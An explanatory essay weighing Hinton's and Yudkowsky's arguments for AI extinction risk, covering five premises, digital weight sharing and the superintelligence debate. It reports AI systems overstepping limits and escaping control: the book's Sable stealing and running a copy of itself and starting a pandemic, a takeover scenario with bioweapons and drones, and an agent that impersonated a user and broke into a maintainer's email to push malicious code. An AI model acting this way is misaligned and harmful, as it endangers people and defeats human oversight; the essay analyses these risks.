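# Hinton and Yudkowsky's arguments for AI extinction risk, and the counter-arguments

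## The extinction claim and its five premises

Some AI researchers believe that future AI systems far more capable than people could cause human extinction, even if no one wanted that outcome. They fear a system that pursues a goal of its own, or takes a human instruction too far, when people are in the way. Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known advocates of this view. They reached it about two decades apart and differ a good deal in how sure they are.

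### Hinton and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Hinton has spent his career studying neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. In 1986 he proposed a way of predicting the next word in a sequence, which CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* presents as the foundation of today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots. He worked at the University of Toronto, joined Google in 2013, and later won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*, 2025). For most of that time he thought smarter machines would be good news. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he and his peers had simply assumed so (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to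 keep it under control.

Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, reports that Hinton's change of mind became public when he left Google in 2023, and that he partly regrets his life's work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. Two months later Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind. Hinton saw "a significant chance" of it, but added that people could still do a lot to prevent it and were not trying nearly hard enough.

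Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and self-taught researcher. In 2000 he co-founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Within a few years he decided that such AI would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and he has worked on that problem ever since. He no longer expects anyone to solve it in time. On April 1, 2022 he announced, half as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", and wrote that survival was unattainable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) finds his pessimism unchanged since.

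Yudkowsky's fullest statement for a general audience is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and published in September 2025. Its thesis is that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Because this thesis is conditional, a reader could accept all of it and still expect to live, because they think governments will forbid the project or researchers will find very different methods first.

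AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's three parts. In part one, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AI systems without understanding them, that the systems end up with drives nobody chose, and that people would lose a conflict with a smarter system that had such drives. Part two is a story about an AI named Sable, which steals a copy of itself, runs that copy unwatched, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic self-copying factories and covers the Earth with power plants. In part three, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. They cite the Cold War and ozone depletion as dangers that humanity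 has handled before.

### Training, weights, agents and goals

A neural network is in effect a very long formula. The computer turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers stored in the network, and calculates a probability for each word that might come next. Researchers call the stored numbers weights, and these contain everything the network has learned.

A network's weights start out random, so given "The capital of France is", an untrained network rates "Paris" no more likely than "turnip". The training program compares this output with the actual next word in the text, "Paris". It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would have made "Paris" more or less likely, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that makes it more likely. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the rate at which the error grows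 as *w* grows and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program then repeats the process on the next piece of text. For a large language model, this takes months and covers trillions of words.

Developers usually add further rounds of training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

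Engineers choose the formula, the examples and the scoring, and training produces the weights. The engineers never write a rule such as "be honest" and install it. No one can look at the 500 billion weights afterwards and tell what behaviour they will produce, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted". Kraus reports that they compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour.

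An agent is an AI system that receives a task and some tools, such as a browser or a computer. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent takes an action, looks at the result and chooses the next action until it finishes or gives up. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay for the book's anniversary, dates the rise of agents to 2025, when programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex began to automate programming tasks that take several hours.

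In this dispute, a system has a goal if its actions keep steering towards some outcome when circumstances change. Neither side has to assume that the system feels desire. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win in this sense, because it defends its queen, sets traps and reliably pushes the game towards a win whatever the opponent does.

Alignment is how closely an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people generally, intend. Hinton says that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want. A system can also behave well without being fully aligned, since it may give answers that people like while pursuing a different goal.

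Superintelligence means AI that substantially exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, including science, strategy and persuasion. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes use a stricter definition, a system "smarter than humanity collectively". Both definitions go well beyond artificial general intelligence, a looser term for AI with roughly human breadth. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid that term because people disagree so much about what it means. No superintelligence exists yet. Present systems are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and they matter to the argument as evidence about what may come.

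### Extinction, disempowerment and ordinary harm

Extinction means the death of every human being. A plague that killed 99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave 83 million alive, so an extinction scenario has to explain how the survivors die too. The forecasting group AI Futures Project does this in a scenario that Wennerberg (2026) quotes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* In it, an AI spreads dormant biological weapons through major cities, triggers them once nearly everyone is infected, and sends drones after the people left in bunkers and submarines.

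In disempowerment, people survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. Hinton described a mild form of it in an interview that Ma (2026) covered in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people because that is the way to get things done. People in such a world might live comfortably, but they would have little say over where it was going.

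Reports of the debate often conflate extinction with AI takeover. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, describes Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, but in an earlier interview that Fortune reported, Hinton gave the same range for AI taking over.

Ordinary harm from misuse or accident, however serious, is separate from the extinction claim. In misuse, the harmful purpose belongs to a person. Hinton's example is a ruler such as Vladimir Putin who gives an AI a malicious goal. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described an accident at the Toronto lecture. During a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to the software site GitHub to complete its assigned challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent that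 posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request, and it broke into the maintainer's email. No one had intended this, but people found out and could respond. According to the extinction argument, people will one day lose that ability.

### The five premises

The argument from superintelligence to extinction has five steps.

1. Superiority: people will build AI far more able than themselves.
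2. Power-seeking: that AI will pursue goals, and so will seek resources, its own survival and control.
3. Misalignment: training will not reliably give it goals that leave room for people.
4. Loss of control: people will not be able to control or correct it in time.
5. Extinction: everyone dies as a result.

Neither man numbers the steps this way. The closest version is in MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2024), which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote with four colleagues. *The Problem* says that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level (premise 1), and that goal-directed behaviour (premise 2) and wrong goals (premise 3) are very likely. It merges premises 4 and 5 into one claim, that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Separating them is useful because a person may believe that humanity would lose control but doubt that everyone would then die.

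The conclusion needs all five premises to be true. If *p*₁ is the probability of premise 1, and each later *p* is the probability of that premise given that all the earlier ones are true, then the probability of extinction by this route is the product *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄*p*₅. If each probability is 99%, the product is about 95%. At 90% each it is about 59%, and at 60% each it is about 8%. These figures are illustrations, not anybody's estimates. To support his conclusion, Yudkowsky has to show that every premise is close to certain, while Hinton only has to show that none of them is far-fetched.

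The probability of premise 4 is the chance that people fail to control an AI system, given that it is already much smarter than they are, seeks control and has goals that leave no room for them. Someone who doubts the premise because present systems are easy to switch off is estimating a different probability.

### How sure each man is

Yudkowsky treats premises 2 to 5 as near-certain for any superintelligence built with present methods. He and Soares write that training a mind to succeed trains it "to want", that training it to be nice will not make it want the right things, and that a war between humanity and a superintelligence would resemble a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They call the date, the route and the weapons "hard calls" but the outcome an "easy call", much as anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human player without being able to predict its moves.

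Premise 1 is the only one that Yudkowsky and Soares believe people can still make false, and the treaty they propose is an attempt to do that. They think superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point" if things go on as they are, but they decline to say when.

Hinton is surest of premise 1. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes his message as a warning that the new beings will soon be much smarter than people. On premise 2, Hinton is close to Yudkowsky about control, which he expects a superintelligence to take much of the time. He is more tentative about killing, saying that an AI "may derive subgoals" that lead it to get rid of people.

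Hinton leaves premise 3 open. He told the *Atlantic* that the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal they are given, and that a smarter system might be safer if its main concern were human well-being. He worries that nobody knows how to build such a system.

On premise 4, Hinton observes that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and he compares human supervision of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. He also tells interviewers that research and regulation could still change the result, so he cannot regard the loss of control as settled, even though his comparisons make it sound nearly certain. He states premise 5 only conditionally, saying that a superintelligence could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle.

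### Where the critics break the chain

Breaking the chain takes only one premise, and critics of the extinction claim choose different ones.

Many technology critics do not accept premise 1. Wennerberg reports that the writer Paris Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that exaggerates what AI companies' products can do and distracts from more ordinary harms. Some researchers, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, object on technical grounds because they doubt that today's kind of language model leads to superintelligence. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, objects to the forecast more than to any one premise. He told an interviewer that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the extinction odds were "not grounded on science".

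Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and the psychologist Steven Pinker dispute premise 2. They think the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than from intelligence itself, so a very intelligent machine need not have it.

Alignment optimists, many of whom work on AI systems, reject premise 3. They think engineers can shape a system's goals well enough, partly because engineers can pause training, run tests and make changes, and partly because current AI can help align future systems. Kraus does not share their confidence, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have failed to rule out their view.

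Those who reject premise 4 argue that intelligence is not the same as power. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would still have to get past computer security, cheap AI monitors that read everything it writes, and perhaps billions of other capable agents whose goals don't include its success. Earlier accidents would also have made people more cautious. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", roughly fit this group, though they also have doubts about premise 1.

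Some critics dispute premise 5 while granting nearly everything else. The commentator Oliver Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, supposes that a superintelligence exists, has goals incompatible with human ones and regards people as a threat, and asks why it would then exterminate them. Such a system could instead bargain with people, deceive them, deter them, make itself impossible to switch off, or leave for the far larger resources of space. In several of these cases humanity survives but never regains control, so Kornetzke's argument so far gives a reason to doubt extinction but not disempowerment.

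## Digital minds: Hinton's reason for expecting machines to overtake people

Hinton is surest of premise 1, that people will build AI far more able than themselves. He is confident partly because he has watched AI improve, and partly because digital computers can pass knowledge to one another in a way that brains cannot, which he thinks makes them better learners. He expects the eventual gap to be enormous. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that he said in Arona, Spain, in October 2026 that people will one day not understand things AI tells them, just as rats do not understand prime numbers.

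### Mortal and immortal computation

An ordinary computer program gives the same results on any suitable machine, so a programmer can specify exactly what the machine will do without knowing which one will run the program. The chips that make this possible need very precise manufacturing and a lot of power.

In a 2022 paper, "The Forward-Forward Algorithm", Hinton considered giving up that convenience. A machine that learns does not need a person to specify each step, so it could use cheap, low-power analog circuits, which represent numbers as physical quantities such as voltages. No two such circuits behave exactly alike. A learning procedure would fit the connection strengths, or weights, to the quirks of one machine, and they would be useless in any other. Hinton called this mortal computation because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).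 In immortal computation, the same weights work on any number of machines, so the knowledge survives the loss of any one of them.

Brains are mortal in this sense. In a podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he explains that the weights in his brain would be useless in anyone else's, because neurons differ between brains and his brain has learned to use the particular properties of its own. By contrast, an engineer can save a digital network's weights on tape, throw away the computer, build another and load the weights into it, and the new machine will compute exactly what the old one did. "Immortal" therefore means that the network can be recovered, as long as someone keeps a backup and has a machine to run it on.

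### How copies pool what they learn

People pass on knowledge mostly through language. In Hinton's simplified account, a listener's brain adjusts its connections so that it would have been more likely to produce the speaker's words. AI researchers call the equivalent process between networks distillation. The listener learns more when the words are more surprising. In an interview transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Hinton says that a listener learns little from "fish and chips" but much more from "fish and cucumber".

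Information theory measures surprise in bits. A word carries −log₂ *p* bits if the listener gave it probability *p*, so "chips" carries one bit at a probability of 1/2, and "cucumber" carries ten bits at 1/1,024. A sentence of 20 words that average five bits each carries 100 bits, which is roughly as much as a speaker can convey at once.

Digital networks have a second method. Engineers load identical weights onto many machines and give each machine different text. Each copy calculates how it would change every weight to predict its own text better. The machines then average these proposed changes, and every copy applies the average. Suppose that a certain weight stands at 0.50 in three copies, which propose changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three. With *K* copies, the training step from the previous section becomes

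*w* → *w* − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ)/*K*

where each *g* comes from a different copy's text, and the last one from copy *K*. This is the step a single copy would have taken if it had read all *K* pieces of text itself. A thousand machines can therefore get through a library in something like a thousandth of the time, and each ends up with what all the others learned.

The method works only if the copies match, so that weight number 5,000, for example, does the same job in each of them. Otherwise the average is meaningless. Two brains don't match in this way, and neither do two networks that started from different random weights. Even identical copies diverge if they learn separately for long, so they average their weights after every small update.

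Hinton called this averaging "very democratic" on the Big Technology podcast in June 2026. According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. At 100 bits per sentence, that is ten billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 1,600 years to say that many.

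The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, though, because a trillion bits is the size of the message and only an upper limit on the knowledge in it. A copy that has just read a thousand sentences has taken in about 100,000 bits, so its proposed changes cannot contain more new information than that, even if expressing them takes a trillion numbers. For one exchange to convey as much as ten billion sentences, the copies must first have read about ten billion sentences between them.

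Hinton's figures vary widely. In the abstract for his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he wrote that chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person". University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, written for a June 2025 lecture, repeats the figure of thousands for knowledge but describes digital systems as "millions of times more efficient" at sharing it. Hinton's calculation based on sentences gives a ratio of ten billion to one. These numbers measure different things, and he offers all of them as rough estimates.

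The smallest of these figures, "thousands of times", is about right as a measure of reading, and Hinton's argument doesn't depend on the larger ones. A person who took in a new word every second, day and night, for eighty years would reach about 2.5 billion words. A model that reads ten trillion words in training gets 4,000 times as many.

### Connections, experience and energy

Hinton also told the television interviewer Scott Pelley, as quoted in Digital Scholarship, that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet knew far more. He took this as a sign that chatbots have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

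A brain with 100 trillion connections that lives for 2.5 billion seconds has 40,000 connections for each second, so it has to learn as much as it can from little experience. A chatbot with a trillion connections, trained on ten trillion words, has ten words for each connection, so training has to fit a vast amount of experience into fairly few connections.

Hinton believes that squeezing knowledge into a network also produces insight. His example in the Sana interview is that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could explain why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Both are chain reactions, because a hotter heap produces heat faster and more neutrons produce still more neutrons. Storing one idea that covers both cases takes less room than storing two, so a network under pressure to save space will tend to find what they have in common. Hinton expects such networks to find many analogies that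 no person has noticed. This matters to his case because sharing weights alone explains only why a machine would know more facts.

The squeezing relies on backpropagation, a procedure that starts from the error in the output and works back through the network to calculate *g* for every weight. It needs an exact account of what each part of the network computed, which is available on digital hardware but not on quirky analog hardware. Hinton says backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog machines, and the forward-forward algorithm was his attempt at a substitute. Brains must have some way of determining which connections to strengthen, but Hinton says in another transcript from The Singju Post (2026) that nobody knows what it is.

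The count of connections is weaker evidence than Hinton suggests. A chatbot may know more than a person only because it has read more, in which case its knowledge is little evidence of how well it learns from a given page. Much of the brain is also used for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, which a test of general knowledge doesn't measure.

Brains use far less energy than large digital models. Hinton estimates that a brain runs on 30 watts and a large model on roughly a megawatt, as much power as about 33,000 brains. He spent his last couple of years at Google looking for a way to run language models on low-power analog hardware and never made it work. The cost of power limits how many systems companies can build, but they pay for a training run only once, and any number of machines can then use the weights.

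### What changed Hinton's mind

Until then, Hinton had assumed that AI would become smarter as it became more like the brain. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalls suddenly realizing that digital systems already had something "much better than our brains". His failure with analog hardware had made him appreciate what digital hardware could do. In The Singju Post's interview, he told the hosts of the StarTalk podcast that this had made him really nervous in early 2023.

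Hinton's other reason was that chatbots could explain jokes. He had long believed that a system able to explain why a joke is funny must understand quite a lot. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he says Google's chatbots could do this very well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This persuaded him that the systems were already more capable than he had thought, and weight sharing gave him a reason to expect them to overtake people.

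Hinton took the argument to the public almost at once, in a talk on 25 May 2023 called "Two Paths to Intelligence" (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). He concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. Engineers, including colleagues of his, had averaged weight changes across machines for years, but he now considered the technique more important. In December 2024, he said he wished he had worried sooner and gave a 50% chance of AI becoming smarter than people within roughly four to 19 years (Nobel Prize, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*).

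### Ability without hostile aims

The argument so far does not show that digital minds are dangerous. Hinton thinks they should be less prone to religion and war than people, because they are immortal and did not evolve. University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) reports that he repeated this point in his lecture there, but added that people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control. In University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he says that people may or may not manage to keep smarter machines benevolent.

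At a Toronto lecture in October 2023, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel wondered whether the best AI systems might find people interesting enough to side with them. A system that learns fast could still do that. According to *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (Sorensen, 2023), Hinton's own guess that evening was that the machines "will take over". To get from superior learning to that prediction, he needs premise 2, and he relies on the subgoals he expects a capable system to form.

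### Learning after release

Copies of a model pool their weight changes while a company is training it. After release, the weights in most products stay fixed, so the model learns nothing from a million conversations unless the company later trains on them. Rich Sutton regards this as a basic gap. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and he and Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. One obstacle to continuous learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge, though Sutton calls it "totally curable".

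Hinton concedes part of this. He told Sana that a person who hears "cucumber" out of the blue will be better at picking out the same word through noise five minutes later. He attributes this to temporary changes in the brain's connections, which he calls fast weights. Present networks lack them because computers save effort by processing many pieces of text at once with a single set of weights, which they could not do if each text temporarily changed the weights in its own way. This efficiency helps digital networks learn in bulk, but it is also one reason they adapt poorly on the spot.

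For premise 1, this looks more like a delay than a barrier. A company can train the next version of a model on what happened in many conversations and install it everywhere, while a medical school has to teach every new doctor from the beginning. But this doesn't help when a model needs to use new information before the next version is ready. It can keep written notes, as many agents do, but that is the same slow way people pass on knowledge.

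### The knowledge of whole societies

Hinton usually compares a chatbot with one person, so his figures do not show that AI would outmatch a whole society. No one person knows how to build a jet engine, but people pool knowledge through books, schools, firms and scientific journals, and a surgeon can rely on an anaesthetist without learning the anaesthetist's job. An AI that knows thousands of times more than any individual may still know less than humanity does, and it got most of its knowledge from human writing.

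They do suggest where it would have an advantage. A library may hold two facts that together solve a problem, but someone has to know both and see the connection. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton learned, on the morning of his May 2026 talk in New York, that an AI had proved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply to it. AI systems can also use human libraries and work inside human institutions, so they can combine the methods people already have with weight sharing, which people cannot do.

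### Scarce data and learning from contradictions

People learn from far less data than machines do. A person who heard one word every second would have heard about 630 million words by age twenty, yet twenty-year-olds can speak fluently, drive a car and hold down a job. Hinton partly concedes this when he contrasts the brain's many connections with its short life. The difference matters most where examples are rare. A company can run ten thousand copies of a model, but there have been too few nuclear crises for each copy to study a different one.

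Hinton replies in part that he expects models to get more data from video and, eventually, from handling objects. He also argues that a network can become more accurate than the data it learns from. In an old experiment that he described to Sana, he gave half of the training examples wrong labels and trained a network on them to recognize handwritten digits. Its error rate still fell to 5% or less, probably because the right labels agreed with one another while the wrong ones were scattered over the other digits. The method would fail if the errors were consistent, for example if half of all the sevens were labeled "one".

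By 2026 Hinton had a more ambitious reply, which he gave at the New York event. He argued that a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion and find that it contradicts another belief. This shows that a belief needs to change, so the contradiction can serve as a training signal without new data. Hinton concluded that language models could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data" and, according to Lichtenberg, added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees.

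Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to A, 90% to "if A, then B" and only 30% to B. If the first two figures are right, B must have a probability of at least 80%, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, and training can push the model to make them consistent.

Hinton cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a precedent. One part of the program estimated how good a position was without looking ahead. Another part played the position forward many times to get a more accurate estimate, and training then brought the first part's estimates closer to the more accurate ones. By learning from games it generated itself, AlphaGo went from imitating human experts to beating them.

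The rules of Go settle who won, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. But in most other subjects, a contradiction shows only that at least one belief is wrong, not which one. In the example above, the model could become consistent by raising B to 80% or by lowering A to 40%, and arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. Its beliefs could also end up perfectly consistent but false, as a conspiracy theorist's sometimes are.

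Gary Marcus does not address this problem in his published rebuttal. He objected to Hinton calling language models "beings", but a system with no inner life could still detect that its answers conflict. Sutton addresses the problem more directly. He and Javed call synthetic data, or training material generated by AI, "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator and a learner has to keep correcting itself against it. If they are right, learning from contradictions will take AI furthest in subjects such as mathematics, and elsewhere AI will need experiments and observation. These take time, but many copies could do them at once and then average what they learned.

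## Superintelligence: whether machines can far exceed human ability

Hinton is confident in premise 1 mostly because of how digital machines learn. Yudkowsky starts from the brain, which he regards as one of many workable designs and far from the best. The premise doesn't require a perfect or all-knowing machine.

### No reason to stop at the human level

A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy in food, but a data centre has neither limit. Humans were also, as far as anyone knows, the first species on Earth intelligent enough to build a technological civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build one, since they started as soon as they could.

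Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that machines could think much faster than people. A transistor can switch a billion times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. If it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one firing, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster and could do a year's thinking in under an hour. This calculation assumes that somebody knows how to make transistors do what neurons do, so it describes what the hardware would allow rather than what engineers can build.

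Machines are also easy to copy. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a good researcher, but a company with one AI that capable could run thousands of copies once it had enough chips. The copies could also pool what they learned by sharing weights.

Games are the clearest case of machines exceeding human ability. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. The next year DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. People had studied Go for well over two thousand years, yet their best play was far below what was possible. Few other subjects, however, allow unlimited practice with a clear winner.

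The last part of the case is that AI can do AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at all such tasks would therefore design better machines than people can, and those would design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Premise 1 could be true without one, since research led by people might also produce machines that exceed human ability, only later. But an explosion would turn a small lead over people into a huge one, perhaps before anyone had time to react.

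### Pinker and Alexander on the nature of intelligence

Steven Pinker thinks this picture depends on a mistaken idea of what intelligence is. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's extinction scenario, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and gave his arguments there. He objected that the "doomers" treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, to clever people, to AI and finally to omniscience. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

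Pinker had explained the idea more fully four years earlier in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By this definition, whether a basketball tactic is clever depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose. Pinker inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. The best driving program, for example, does not also need to be good at babysitting. He predicted that there would be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

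In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander answers without defining intelligence. He writes that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, an earlier model in the same OpenAI series, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but knows of no good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

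He also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders that Gary Marcus had found in GPT-3. GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker said that chatbots failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. These misses count against Pinker's judgement of language models, but he could still be right that intelligence is not a single quantity.

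Alexander cites evidence from psychology that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize in a number called *g*. Researchers have since found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander sees the same pattern across generations of AI. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without being trained specifically for those skills.

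Pinker had already compared *g* to horsepower in 2022, a meaningful number that does not explain how a car moves. The pattern in AI could also be explained without a general power of intelligence, because each new generation of models gets more computing power, more text and more kinds of training at once. Cars likewise became faster, safer and quieter over the same century, though no single ingredient accounts for all three improvements.

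But premise 1 concerns a long list of tasks and doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. A machine could overtake people at every task by a different mechanism each time. According to Alexander's evidence, developers may not have to build those mechanisms one by one, because the same training improves many skills together. These points also respond to Brock (2026), who argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He notes that two researchers who collected experts' definitions of intelligence found about seventy, hardly any of which agreed. A machine that did better science, planned better and persuaded better than any person would fit the premise under any of those definitions.

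Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker the point "for calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir" and asks what Alexander's machine is supposed to be smarter *at*. That is the right question to ask about any particular system, and current systems are smarter than people at some things but not others.

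### How far thinking can replace experiments

Pinker's other point, that knowledge has to come from the world, is harder to answer. In the 2022 exchange, Aaronson asked him to imagine an AI that thinks exactly as Albert Einstein did but a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, Aaronson argued, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added fast copies of other geniuses, who could all talk to one another, and asked whether they would not soon dominate the world's intellectual life.

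Pinker replied that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra yes-or-no choice in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a machine that checks them a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson objected that his example already accounted for this, because the simulated Einstein has the real Einstein's talent for going straight to the promising theories, rather than checking them at random, as well as the extra speed.

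Pinker also argued that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials take time to produce data however fast scientists think, so thinking a thousand times faster will not make science a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect far less delay. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of their book, finds this at odds with their own claim that systems which grow, such as neural networks and peacocks, are too complex for anyone to predict in detail. Living cells are such systems too, and the review concludes that even a very intelligent designer would have to work by trial and error.

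The review is more convincing about biology. Even a superintelligent machine can't deduce a fact that the existing data leave open, and a trial that measures survival after five years takes five years. But slow experiments limit how fast people can learn too, and a machine could still make better use of the data available. Einstein, for example, made better use of evidence that was mostly available to other physicists in 1904.

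The need for experiments also holds back some subjects much more than others. Mathematics needs almost none, and AI experiments run on computers, so a developer can do many at once and get some results within hours. Pinker's limit therefore restricts AI research less than most fields, and AI research is what AI would have to get better at for an intelligence explosion.

### Whether language models can get there

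Other critics accept that superintelligence may be possible but don't believe that today's kind of AI will lead to it. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine and that many major inventions are still missing. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (10 September 2026), he writes that making language models larger "won't be nearly enough". He dismisses the hope that the models will work out the rest themselves as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s and that lets them avoid the technical details. He adds that language models are only one branch of AI, and that the systems behind self-driving cars and protein research have little to do with them.

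Yann LeCun thinks that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of possible actions, and that predicting the next word is a poor way to get one. He has often compared a language model with a four-year-old, who has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes (about two million bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours), about as much data as a large model reads in text. But the child's data show how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them, much of which nobody writes down. LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded a company to build systems that learn world models from video and other sensory data.

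He has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long tasks, because they produce one word after another. If each word has a probability *e* of being a fatal mistake, the chance that *n* words contain none is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 37% for a thousand words and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand words.

Measurements of AI performance on long tasks are strong evidence against that prediction. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures how long software tasks take people, then works out the task length at which a model fails about half the time. Understanding AI lists the results as follows.

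| Model | Released | Length of task for a human programmer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

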